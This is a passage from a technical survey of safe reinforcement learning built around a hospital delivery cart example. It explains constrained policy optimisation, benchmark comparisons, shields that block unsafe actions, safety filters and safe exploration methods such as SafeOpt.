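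Xu and colleagues prove that after T updates, CRPO's shortfall in reward and excess cost are both on the order of 1/√T, plus an error that shrinks as the neural network gets wider. In the best earlier result for a multiplier method, excess cost fell only as 1/T^(1/4). Halving the excess takes 4 times as many updates under CRPO's bound and 16 times as many under the older one. In tests on balancing a pole and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two costs, CRPO got within its limits sooner than a multiplier method with a tuned step size and held the costs closer to the limits.

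### Barriers that keep the policy inside

All these methods allow a policy to go over budget and then correct it. Interior-point methods try to prevent this by adding a barrier to the objective:

maximise J(π) + μ ln(d − J_c(π)).

The logarithm falls without limit as the cost approaches the budget. Reducing the slack from 10 units to 1 lowers the objective by 2.3μ, and so does reducing it from 1 to 0.1. If an agent starts within budget and takes small enough steps, its cost should therefore never reach the budget.

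The main difficulty for the cart is that training must start within budget. An untrained policy generally exceeds the budget, so the barrier would have to take the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined. Stooke and colleagues add that noisy cost estimates cause the same problem. If the true cost is 24 but a batch of runs averages 26, the algorithm has no valid objective even though the policy is within budget. The barrier also keeps the final policy's cost somewhat below the budget, so the policy earns less reward than the limit allows, and the designer must tune μ. The approach makes most sense for a hospital that already has a cautious driving policy and wants to improve it.

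### What the theory guarantees

Replacing the budget with a penalty of λ per unit of cost gives the right answer if the lowest value of g(λ) equals the highest reward achievable within budget, a property called strong duality. For a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, this follows from a change of variables. Let x(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. Expected reward and cost are linear in these shares, and so are the constraints that determine which shares a policy can produce. The problem is then a linear programme, so strong duality holds whenever some policy meets the budget.

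In the earlier example of two corridors, the fast corridor earns 10 at a cost of 0.3, the slow one earns 6 at 0.1, and the budget is 0.2. At λ = 20, both have the same Lagrangian value, 10 − 20 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 6 − 20 × (0.1 − 0.2) = 8, which is the lowest value of g. It equals the reward of the best policy within the budget, which takes each corridor half the time.

Now suppose the cart's policy can only choose one corridor. The best reward within budget drops to 6, but the lowest value of g is still 8. No multiplier can close this gap of 2, because it exists only when the policy cannot mix corridors. A neural network has a milder form of the same weakness, since it cannot represent every mixture of the policies it can represent. According to Xu and colleagues, later work proved strong duality for more general problems under certain assumptions, but the optimiser must still find the best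 policy for each multiplier, which training a neural network does not guarantee. The guarantee for CSPO, for example, concerns points where small changes no longer help, which may be far from the best policy.

The theory applies even less well when harm is rare, because the algorithm estimates the cost from a small sample of runs. Suppose the cart hits someone in 1 run out of 1,000, exactly the budget, and the algorithm updates after every 20 runs. In 98% of updates it measures a cost of zero and lowers the multiplier. In the other 2% it measures at least 0.05, or 50 times the budget. These estimates are correct on average, but over 20,000 runs only about 20 of the 1,000 updates would contain any information about which behaviour causes collisions.

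Convergence theorems guarantee little about the policies used during training. Stooke and colleagues note that proofs for multiplier methods require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies may violate the constraint before the multiplier takes full effect. CRPO's theorem covers a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check, but not the policies that failed, which the cart would also have used. Average cost can also be misleading. In the corridor example, training could alternate forever between a policy that always takes the fast corridor and one that always takes the slow one. Their average cost would meet the budget, but every second policy would exceed it.

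The multiplier update does give one simple guarantee about training as a whole. Each update raises λ by at least α times the measured excess, so adding up all the updates gives

total excess over training ≤ (final λ − initial λ) / α.

Suppose the hospital budgets 0.1 scuffs per run, measures the average over 20 runs and uses a step size of 1, and the multiplier rises from 0 to 20. The excesses then add up to at most 20, which means at most 400 scuffs beyond the 2,000 the budget allowed. The hospital can calculate this limit only after training, because it depends on the final multiplier.

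### How the methods compare

For years the standard test bed was Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI released in 2019. Robots cross an arena to reach goals or press buttons, and incur a cost when they touch hazards. Stooke and colleagues report that simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better in the comparison published with Safety Gym, despite CPO's stronger theory.

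A successor, Safety Gymnasium, appeared in 2023. Belouadah and colleagues used it to compare twelve methods on nine tasks. They trained each method for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25, and ran each experiment five times. The table shows reward and then cost at the end of training for five of the methods on the four navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian combines the ordinary multiplier method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that keeps each policy update small.

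| Method | CarButton | CarGoal | PointButton | PointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.52 / 25.8 | 27.70 / 26.8 | 9.05 / 24.1 | 21.78 / 22.0 |
| PID multiplier | −1.36 / 32.7 | 6.23 / 24.6 | 1.39 / 24.0 | 6.36 / 25.1 |
| CPO | 0.85 / 33.3 | 26.67 / 27.4 | 7.02 / 25.0 | 22.58 / 26.9 |
| Interior-point | 1.13 / 34.7 | 27.41 / 27.1 | 7.92 / 28.6 | 23.35 / 27.5 |
| CSPO | 0.70 / 23.4 | 27.11 / 24.0 | 10.15 / 24.4 | 23.79 / 23.7 |

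CSPO stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian and the PID method each did so on five. The interior-point method, which is designed to stay within the limit, did so on only one. CSPO's developers ran the comparison and chose its correction strength separately for navigation and running tasks, so its lead may be smaller elsewhere. On one running task, CSPO earned a reward of 2,008, while another method within the limit earned 2,871.

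Even CSPO often exceeded the cost limit during training. On CarGoal, its average cost was above the limit in about 117 of 500 training rounds, compared with 141 for PPO-Lagrangian and 148 for the PID method. The methods differed more in how long violations lasted. On CarGoal, CSPO took an average of 4.2 rounds to get back within the limit, compared with 7.2 for PPO-Lagrangian. On a hopping task, the averages were 2.3 and 20.7 rounds.

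The poor rewards for PID control conflict with other results. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026), which is mainly about financial markets, also tested both methods on three Safety Gymnasium tasks. PPO-Lagrangian had costs of 38.4, 48.5 and 85.4. PID control cut these to 18.5, 20.8 and 35.8 and reduced reward by only 9% to 13%. On the point robot's goal task, PPO-Lagrangian was well over the cost limit in one paper and safely under it in the other. Tuning and implementation seem to matter at least as much as the choice of method, so a hospital should not choose an algorithm based on a single table of results.

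Violations are also common in other recent comparisons. In *SteinGate* (2026), multiplier methods repeatedly exceeded the cost limit, and standard CPO and two of its variants behaved very differently although all three use the same kind of trust region. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* reports violation rates below 0.5% for its method on two navigation tasks, with rewards close to the best of the older methods. On a racing-car task, the method kept violations low only by giving up reward.

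### When the cost comes from a few labels

In all these experiments, the simulator supplied the true cost. For harms such as crowding a patient, the cart has only a cost model fitted to 400 answers, and the algorithms above treat its predictions as exact. If the model captures 80% of the true cost, training will settle at a predicted cost of 25 and a true cost of about 31. Better control of the multiplier doesn't close this gap, because it only steadies the predicted cost.

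Training also favours policies whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose two shortcuts through waiting areas save the same time and both have a true cost of 0.3. The budget is 0.1, and the model predicts a cost of 0.3 for the first shortcut but 0.05 for the second. The cart will take the second shortcut on every run, and the multiplier will fall to zero because the predicted cost is under budget. A model that is accurate on average can therefore still be badly wrong about the policy that training selects. Li and colleagues likewise warn that a standard preference model underestimates expected cost, which leads to dangerous policies.

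Errors in a learned cost can be harmful even when the simulator provides the true cost of each step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), agents that set the multiplier from a neural network's estimate of future cost failed to learn safe policies because the estimate was biased. Using the cost measured in each run fixed the problem. The hospital should likewise use sensors to count scuffs and contacts where it can, give them their own budget and multiplier, and reserve the learned cost for harms that only people can judge.

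For those harms, the designers can make the cost pessimistic by training several cost models and using the highest prediction, or by adding a margin that grows with the models' disagreement. Achiam and colleagues used a similar method to offset CPO's approximation errors. They added the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state soon afterwards to each step's cost, which almost completely made up for the errors. The drawback of a pessimistic cost is that the cart will also avoid places that are merely unfamiliar. And if all the models miss the same harm, their predictions will be similar and too low.

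A simpler remedy is to tighten the budget. If the model misses a fifth of the true cost, a budget of 20 keeps the true cost to 25. The multiplier is roughly the reward lost for each unit taken off the budget. In the corridor example, cutting the budget from 0.2 to 0.15 means taking the fast corridor a quarter of the time instead of half. Reward falls from 8 to 7, which is the multiplier of 20 times the cut of 0.05. The hospital can use the multiplier to decide how much reward to give up for a safety margin, but the margin it needs depends on the size of the model's error.

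Only new labels can measure that error. The designers could hold back 200 of the 400 answers, have staff label 40 recent runs at each of five points in training, and refit the model each time. This catches large mistakes but, as before, reveals little when unsafe runs are rare. It also leaves fewer answers for training the first model, and the multiplier has to adjust after each refit because its value was based on the old model's predictions.

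### Where a limit on average cost is enough

These methods suit harms that the hospital can tolerate while the cart learns. Wall scuffs are a good example because sensors can count them, they happen often enough to give a useful signal in every batch, and exceeding the limit means only some extra repainting. An ordinary multiplier with a proportional term would be a reasonable first choice, since it is simple and the cost curve shows the designers whether it is working. CRPO is worth trying if the multiplier is hard to tune.

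They also suit training in simulation, where 117 bad rounds out of 500 hurt nobody and only the final policy matters. The hospital would still have to test that policy, and it should keep several recent versions, because training oscillates and the last update may have left the policy over the cost limit.

Neither method is enough to prevent collisions with patients during training on the ward, because the multiplier rises only after the cart has hit someone and CPO's recovery step begins only after a policy has exceeded the cost limit. To meet that part of its specification, the hospital needs something that can block an unsafe movement before the cart makes it.

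## Blocking unsafe actions before they happen: shields

A shield checks each action the cart proposes and blocks the dangerous ones before they take effect. It works the same way whatever the cart has learned, so it protects patients as well on the first training run as on the last. The designers have to supply a rule that defines danger and a model of how danger arises.

### How to build a shield

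Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, set out the classical method:

1. Write the safety rule as an automaton, like the one for the linen rule, and give it an error state that it enters when the cart breaks the rule. For "never drive down the stairs", it needs only one safe state and the error state.
2. Build an abstraction of the environment, a coarse model that lists what could happen after each action. It needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, but it must include everything that the real environment could do.
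3. Combine the two into a game. An imagined opponent picks what the environment does, within the limits of the abstraction, and the cart picks its actions. Compute the winning region, which contains every state from which the cart can avoid the error state for ever, whatever the opponent does.
4. While the cart is running, allow only actions that are certain to keep it in the winning region.

To find the winning region, start with the set W₀ of all states that don't break the rule, and repeatedly discard any state from which no action is certain to stay inside:

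W_{k+1} = {s in W_k : some action leads only to states in W_k}.

The abstraction has finitely many states, so at some point there is nothing left to discard.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the controller must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve once the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The rule is only that the tank must not overflow. The 93-litre limit comes from solving the game, which had 602 states and took less than a second to solve.

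### Stopping the cart before the stairs

Suppose a corridor of square cells leads to a staircase. The cart's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, which changes its speed by at most 1, and then moves at the new speed. It falls if it moves more cells than are free ahead of it.

The first round of the computation discards the states in which even braking sends the cart over the edge immediately. These are speed 2 with no free cells, and speed 3 with zero or one free cell. The second round discards speed 3 with two free cells, because braking would leave the cart at speed 2 with no free cells, a state the first round discarded. The third round discards nothing.

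Now suppose the floor may be wet, so that a moving cart may slide one cell further than intended. The opponent decides when it slides, and the cart needs more room:

| Speed | Free cells needed, dry floor | Free cells needed, floor may be wet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |

When the cart is at speed 2 with four free cells ahead and the floor is dry, the shield lets it brake or hold its speed. The shield blocks acceleration, which would leave one free cell at speed 3. If the floor may be wet, holding could leave one free cell at speed 2, so the cart has to brake on every approach, even if the floor is wet only one day a year.

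Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the cart never breaks the rule as long as the real environment stays within the abstraction. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far could then cause a violation no matter what the cart did next.

The shield's guarantee ends if something happens that the abstraction ruled out. The construction counts such an event as a win for the cart, so from then on the shield allows every action. The hospital should override this so that the cart stops and calls a porter.

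### Masking actions or correcting them

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. This is also called masking, and it requires a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. A post-shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces unsafe proposals with safe actions. It works even with a finished policy that was never designed for a shield. The agent can also rank several actions, in which case the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

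Correction raises a question about learning. Suppose the cart proposes accelerating near the stairs and the shield brakes instead. The cart can learn about braking from the reward that follows, but it also needs some value for accelerating. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options:

- **Penalise the proposed action.** The cart learns that accelerating there is bad without ever trying it.
- **Give it the reward that the replacement earned.** The cart then has no reason to stop proposing it, which does no harm while the shield is on.

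Neither option makes it safe to remove the shield after training, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

In one experiment, a robot had to visit two areas of a grid while another agent circled the middle. Only the version that ranked three actions and gave no penalty found the best path. Shields also sped up learning in several tests. A simulated car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without, which was still crashing at the end of training.

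Sharing the replacement's reward is riskier when the shield is still learning. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) points out that an inaccurate shield may let a dangerous but rewarding action through early on, and the agent can then get stuck proposing it. The paper gives every rejected action a value of zero and proves that learning still converges to the best policy among the permitted actions. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If the cart lost a point for every step of delay, zero would be the best value available, and the cart would learn to prefer blocked actions. The hospital would have to shift its rewards so that none were negative before using this method.

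### When every action carries some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely. If its abstraction includes the possibility that a visitor steps out of any side room in the hospital, the cart might be unable to move. A probabilistic shield instead allows actions whose risk is low enough. It usually calculates the probability of an eventual catastrophe if the agent takes the action and then acts as safely as possible, and compares this probability with a threshold or with the risk of the safest action.

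Small risks can add up, however. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example with three stages. The last stage carries an unavoidable 10% risk. At each of the first two, the agent can either proceed safely or take an action with an extra 10% risk. Suppose the limit for the whole run is 20%. Taking the risky action at the first stage and proceeding safely at the second gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which is under the limit. The calculation is the same at the second stage, so a rule based only on the current state allows the risky action again. An agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, which is over the limit.

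If a shield allowed the cart a risk of 1 in 10,000 at every step, the risk per run could reach 2%.

A shield that looks only a short way ahead causes a similar problem. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding one with delayed danger, each taking 100 steps. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of runs when the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, and always safe when it looked at least 100 steps ahead.

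### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Remembering past risks would solve the three-stage problem, but Heck and colleagues prove that a more fundamental problem remains. Suppose a lift takes the cart to floor A or floor B with equal probability. On each floor, the cart can take a safe route or a short cut that always ends in a collision. The probability of a collision must not exceed 0.5.

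A policy that takes the short cut on only one floor, whether A or B, has a risk of exactly 0.5, which is within the limit. A policy that takes it on both floors has a risk of 1. When the cart arrives on floor A and proposes the short cut, the shield can't determine which policy is running, because it can't observe what the cart would have done on floor B. If it blocks the short cut, it interferes with the acceptable policy that takes it only on floor A. If it allows the short cut, it must block the one on floor B, which interferes with the acceptable policy that takes it only there.

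For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. With a limit of 0, the classical shield does both.

Heck and colleagues propose three ways to deal with this. An optimistic shield treats the agent as though it would be as careful as possible on every path it didn't take. It adds up the extra risk along the current path,

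Σ P(reaching step k) × (risk of the choice at step k − lowest possible risk there),

and allows a choice while this sum is no more than the limit minus the lowest risk achievable from the start. A pessimistic shield treats the agent as though it would be as reckless as possible elsewhere, and allows a risky choice only after the agent has been careful enough on the current path. A saturated shield enforces the limit and could not allow any additional policy without breaking it.

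In the lift example, the sum on either floor is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, so the optimistic shield allows both short cuts:

| Shield | Short cut on floor A | Short cut on floor B | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Allows | Allows | 1 |
| Pessimistic | Blocks | Blocks | 0 |
| Saturated, favouring A | Allows | Blocks | 0.5 |
| Saturated, evenly split | Allows with probability up to 0.5 | Allows with probability up to 0.5 | 0.5 |

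The two saturated shields are equally safe, so the hospital has to decide which floor's short cut it values more.

No known algorithm computes a saturated shield directly. Heck and colleagues approximate one by starting with only the safest actions and adding choices from a log of the agent's behaviour, keeping each addition only if the highest possible risk stays within the limit. The order matters because an unimportant choice added early can use up the risk that a useful one needed. The shield can also grow during training, but only between runs. If it could change during a run, it might allow the short cut on whichever floor the cart reached, A or B, for a total risk of 1.

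In a simulated drone delivery task with a risk limit of 0.2, an agent that ignored safety had a risk of 0.24. A classical shield let through 21% of the agent's choices. A shield built from logs let through 66% and kept the risk at 0.2, while a heuristic that judged each state separately blocked nothing. On a power-management task with a limit of 0.01, the same heuristic allowed a risk of 0.479. It sometimes did better, as on a larger delivery task, where it let through 92% of choices at a risk of 0.139, compared with 74% for the shield built from logs. The heuristic may be safe, but designers can't rely on it. All these shields require the exact transition probabilities, which a hospital won't have.

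### Shields when the probabilities are unknown

A shield can use probabilities estimated from data, but it can be unsafe if it treats the estimates as exact. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead calculate a confidence interval for each transition probability and require safety for every combination of probabilities within the intervals. This is again a game against an imagined opponent, who now picks the worst probabilities within the intervals.

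Suppose the cart has passed a doorway 1,000 times without a collision. The 95% interval still allows a collision probability of up to 0.37%. The guarantee holds only if every interval is correct, so the 5% chance of error has to be split across all the transitions in the model. With 10,000 transitions, the upper limit for the doorway rises to about 1.3%. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take about 129,000 passes without a collision.

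To control the risk over a whole run, their shield gives the agent a violation budget, which starts at the permitted probability of breaking the rule. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to every state that might come next. The shield allows the action if

highest expected next budget, over all probabilities in the intervals ≤ current budget.

Each next state must receive at least the lowest risk that the shield can guarantee from there.

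For example, suppose the cart has a risk budget of 0.02, and an action leads to a busy lobby with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2 and otherwise to an empty corridor. Even with careful driving, the risk in the lobby is 0.05. The cart could assign 0.06 to the lobby and 0.01 to the corridor, since 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.02. With less data, the upper bound on the probability of reaching the lobby might be 0.5. The lobby alone would then use 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, which exceeds the budget, so the shield would block the action. More data can therefore let the shield allow more actions.

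The budget also solves the problem with the lift. Before the doors open, a policy that takes the short cut on floor A assigns a budget of 1 to that floor and 0 to floor B, while a policy that takes the short cut on floor B does the reverse. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields that receive only the agent's choice of action. Here the agent also has to declare how it will divide the risk.

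Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows stays within the limit during and after training. Under further conditions, the best allowed policy earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy, and the gap shrinks as data accumulate. However, data can never prove that an event is impossible, so the designers must either list all possible transitions in advance or assume that each has at least some minimum probability.

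They tested the method on six simulated tasks, including versions of Pacman in which the agent had to avoid a ghost. With too few samples, they sometimes couldn't build a shield. Once they had enough to build one, it met the safety threshold, and reward rose as they added data. A shield based on simple estimates often earned more reward but frequently missed that threshold when samples were scarce. Each result comes from 15 test runs for each of three training seeds, which is too few to confirm the strictest threshold of 99%. The data also came from a simulator that could try every action in every state, which a hospital can't do on real wards.

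### Shields that learn alongside the agent

Brorholt and colleagues do without data collected in advance. In their method, the designers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent trains under a shield that the program recalculates every 1,000 runs from the data collected so far. Normally the shield allows actions that give at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose chance of staying safe is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

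In a task where the agent earned reward by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, the results were as follows:

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Learned during training | 8.27 | 4% |
| Built from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The learned shield made the agent about as safe as the ideal one did, but reduced its reward by more than half. Its threshold doesn't guarantee a limit on risk over a whole run, because the shield doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, 8.3% of runs with the final policy were unsafe.

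That task also showed that a shield can be too cautious. The shield relied on worst-case estimates, so it treated places the agent had seldom visited as dangerous and kept the agent on a familiar but mediocre route, even though a safer one might have existed. To reduce this problem, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield whenever it explored at random, which it did in 5% of steps. This is reasonable in a simulator but not when the agent is treating a patient.

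Goodall and Belardinelli pair the agent with a backup policy that learns only to avoid violations. Each step gets a share of the risk allowed for the whole run, and the shares must add up to no more than that limit. For example, splitting a 2% limit equally over 200 steps gives each step 0.01%. The shield allows an action if the probability of a violation would be below that step's share were the backup policy to take over immediately afterwards. Unlike the adaptive shield, this one therefore limits the risk of the whole run, provided it estimates the probabilities correctly.

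If the designers know the true probabilities, the guarantee applies from the first run. If not, the program has to learn them, and the guarantee starts only after the agent has tried every action in every state a number of times on the order of

(H/ε′)² |S| log(|A||S|/δ).

Here H is the number of steps the shield must look ahead, ε′ is the permitted error, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With H = 20 and ε′ = 0.01%, the first factor alone is 40 billion. The shield may work with far less data, but the theorem gives the hospital no practical assurance.

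Goodall and Belardinelli also compared their method with an earlier shield that passes a budget from state to state. They gave both methods the true probabilities. Their method earned more reward on all four tasks, including 26.3 compared with 19.0 on a grid with bombs. In theory, dividing the budget between possible next states is more flexible, but it gives the agent many more choices to learn about. Both methods were close to the required level of safety, though each fell slightly short on one task.

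### Continuous speeds and steering

So far the cart has chosen from a short list of actions, but real motors accept any speed or steering angle within a range. For such motors, engineers use safety filters that change the proposed action as little as possible.

A safety layer approximates the next step's cost as a linear function of the action, c(s) + g(s)ᵀa, and projects the agent's proposal onto the set of actions that satisfy a limit ξ:

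minimise ‖a′ − a‖² subject to c(s) + g(s)ᵀa′ ≤ ξ.

The cart's speed limit near people is 0.5 metres per second. Suppose it is moving at 0.45, the proposed acceleration is 0.3 metres per second squared, and it will next act in half a second. The corrected acceleration a′ must satisfy 0.45 + 0.5a′ ≤ 0.5, so the safety layer reduces the acceleration to 0.1. With a single constraint, this calculation is almost instantaneous. But a safety layer checks only one step ahead, so it can't prevent a danger that requires braking several steps earlier.

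A control barrier function solves this by building stopping distance into the constraint. The designers choose a function h that is zero or positive only in states from which the cart can stay safe, and the filter requires

h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − κ) h(s_t), with 0 < κ ≤ 1.

If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. For a cart that can slow by 1 metre per second each second, a suitable function for a fixed obstacle is h = distance − v²/2, where v is the speed. At 3 metres from a wall and a speed of 2 metres per second, h is 1. With κ = 0.2, h can fall no lower than 0.8 at the next step, so the cart starts slowing well before it has to brake hard. Finding h is difficult because the designers must make sure that some available action always satisfies the condition, which is much harder for a loaded cart on a ramp among moving people.

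A predictive safety filter doesn't need such a function for the whole ward, because it searches for an escape plan at every step. It looks for actions u₀, u₁, … that

minimise ‖u₀ − a‖² subject to s_{k+1} = f(s_k, u_k), every s_k safe, and s_N in a safe stopping set.

Here a is the proposed action, f is a model of how the cart moves and N is the length of the plan. The cart carries out only u₀ and then plans again. If it can't find a new plan, it follows the rest of the old one to a standstill. In the hospital, the stopping set might be all the places where a parked cart doesn't block a door. Planning takes much more computation than the other two methods. The old plan is also safe only if f was accurate or the designers left a margin for errors in f.

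### What a shield cannot supply

Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the main drawback of their method is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that this is unavoidable, because without one there is no way to know what to block. A simple model is enough for stairs and walls. For people, the hospital has to assume a maximum walking speed, and a running child may exceed it. If it assumes a very high speed to be safe, the cart will hardly move when anyone is in sight.

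The cart must also be able to keep the rule. It can't stop a visitor from walking into it, so a rule against all contact would leave no winning states. "Come to a standstill before any contact" is achievable if people move no faster than the assumed speed and the sensors detect them in time. Even a correct rule can still fail if the sensors misidentify what they detect, such as a patient's outstretched leg as part of the bed.

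For requirements such as "don't crowd patients", nobody can write the automaton. The hospital could instead train a classifier on the staff's safety labels and treat every state it marks as unsafe as an error state. The shield would then plan ahead to avoid those states, but its guarantee would not cover dangers the classifier misses. Planning ahead also magnifies false alarms, because if the classifier wrongly marks a doorway as unsafe, the shield blocks every route that depends on it. SABRE, which permits only actions that all remaining candidate rules classify as safe, protects better against missed dangers but blocks even more at first. Another option, discussed later, is to train a classifier to imitate a person who blocks actions.

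Like an overcautious cost model, a learned shield gets no data that would correct its false alarms, so staff have to judge the blocked actions from imagined clips or recordings of porters. The shield's log can help the hospital choose which actions to ask about. If the shield has blocked all 300 of the cart's attempts to use a doorway, it would be worth using a few of the 400 answers to find out whether the nurses agree.

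## Exploring from a known safe starting point

A shield needs a model of what is dangerous, and the hospital doesn't have one for much of the ward. The cart could collect the missing data itself if it can tell which new behaviour is safe to try. Safe exploration methods start with behaviour the designers already trust and allow a wider range as data come in.

### What the designers have to supply

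Safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge. The designers need to know a safe starting point and have grounds for expecting similar states to be similarly safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* explains that if safety could change abruptly from one state to the next, the agent would learn nothing about neighbouring states by measuring one.

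The starting point can be a set of safe settings, such as the speeds at which porters already push carts. It can also be a cautious policy, which the hospital might write by hand, learn from recordings of porters or train in a simulator.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, first train a "guide" policy in a simulator, where violations are harmless. The guide learns from safety cost alone, with a bonus for moving to distant states so that it explores widely. Because it never sees a task reward, it can later help with many different tasks. In the real world, the guide collects the first runs, and a "student" policy imitates it until the student is safe enough to concentrate on the task. Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the simulator is also safe in reality if the available actions are the same, the real cost budget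 is no smaller, and the simulator preserves everything that affects future cost. The last condition is hard to meet in a hospital because people are difficult to simulate.

Once the agent has a starting point, it explores by being pessimistic about safety and optimistic about reward. Suppose the budget is 0.2, and the cart's data put a new route's expected cost between 0.05 and 0.3 and its reward between 4 and 9. The cart assumes a cost of 0.3 and stays away, because being optimistic about safety as well as reward would lead to collisions. If data from nearby corridors narrow the cost to between 0.05 and 0.15, the route becomes permissible. The cart can then try it because it might earn 9, even though the usual route reliably earns 6. If the cart were pessimistic about reward too, it would never leave its usual route.

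### Widening a safe range of speeds

The classic method, SafeOpt, chooses settings, such as a speed or a dose, rather than whole policies. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) applied it to movie recommendation and spinal cord stimulation in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*.

SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to its measurements. For every setting a, this model gives an estimate μ(a) of how safe the setting is and an uncertainty σ(a), which is small near settings already measured and grows with distance from them. The lowest plausible value is

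l(a) = μ(a) − √β σ(a),

where β controls how cautious the estimate is. SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that safety can change per unit change in the setting. It certifies a new setting a′ if some setting a that it has already certified satisfies

l(a) − L|a − a′| ≥ h,

where h is the lowest acceptable value.

Suppose the hospital wants to find the cart's highest safe speed in a corridor. Staff place a foam dummy 2 metres ahead of the moving cart, order the cart to brake, and measure the remaining gap once it stops. The gap must be at least 0.5 metres. Porters already know that 0.5 metres per second is safe. The designers are confident that, at speeds up to 2 metres per second, each extra 0.1 metres per second shortens the gap by at most 0.2 metres, so L = 2. For simplicity, assume that every measurement is accurate to within 0.1 metres and that the cart always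 tests the fastest speed certified so far.

| Speed tested (m/s) | Gap measured (m) | Lowest plausible gap (m) | Fastest speed now certified (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.14 |
| 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 1.51 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.64 |
| 1.64 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.67 |

After the first test, for example, the cart has 1.28 metres to spare, so it can increase its speed by 1.28/2 = 0.64 metres per second. The increases get smaller as the gap approaches its limit. The true safe limit is 1.73 metres per second, but the cart stops increasing its speed at about 1.67 because it must allow for measurement error.

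The result depends heavily on L. If the designers had assumed L = 1, they would have certified 1.78 metres per second as safe after the first test, and at that speed the cart would have stopped only about 0.42 metres from the dummy.

SafeOpt considers the settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set, and tests whichever has the widest confidence interval, so it doesn't always test the fastest certified setting. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) explain in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* that SafeOpt usually explores the edge of the safe set first and looks for the best setting later. The original SafeOpt treated safety as a minimum level of performance. Berkenkamp and colleagues added separate safety constraints, all of which a new setting must satisfy, and used the method to tune the controller of a flying quadrotor. They also let the model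 account for outside conditions, which for the cart could include the weight of its load.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never tests an unsafe setting and eventually gets within a chosen error ε of the best setting it can safely reach. The proof of this guarantee assumes that the confidence intervals are correct.

### Exploring places as well as settings

A cart can change its speed setting between runs, but it can't jump from one ward to another. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* therefore adds two conditions to SafeOpt's test. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, also requires that the agent can reach the new state from the current safe set and, as described earlier, get back safely.

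In a test on a map of Mars, SafeMDP guided a simulated rover that had to avoid steep slopes and a crater it could not leave. Over 525 measurements, the rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach and never attempted an unsafe move. It soon got stuck when the rule about returning was removed, and drove over the edge of the crater without the safety rule. Another version followed both rules but chose the most uncertain safe move instead of one that might enlarge the safe set. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

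SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the idea to environments with random outcomes, and requires that the agent can travel safely both to a new state and back despite the randomness.

### When safe regions are not connected

Suppose a tall linen cage sways dangerously when the cart travels at between 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second, because the wheels then hit the floor joints at a rhythm that rocks it. The cage is steady below 1.0 and between 1.2 and 1.6. SafeOpt will stop raising the speed at 1.0. More data can't help, because any measurement at a lower speed that certified 1.3 as safe would also certify 1.1, which is unsafe. The hospital would have to accept a slower cart unless it also knew of a safe speed in the upper range.

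*GoSafe* (2021) gets round this by monitoring the system during a test. It learns which states a known safe policy can recover from, tries a setting outside the connected region, and switches to the safe policy if the system is about to leave those states. The sway takes a few seconds to build up, so the cart could accelerate quickly to 1.3 metres per second and slow down if the cage began to move too much. This wouldn't work if the danger appeared without warning.

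### Earlier methods with a backup policy

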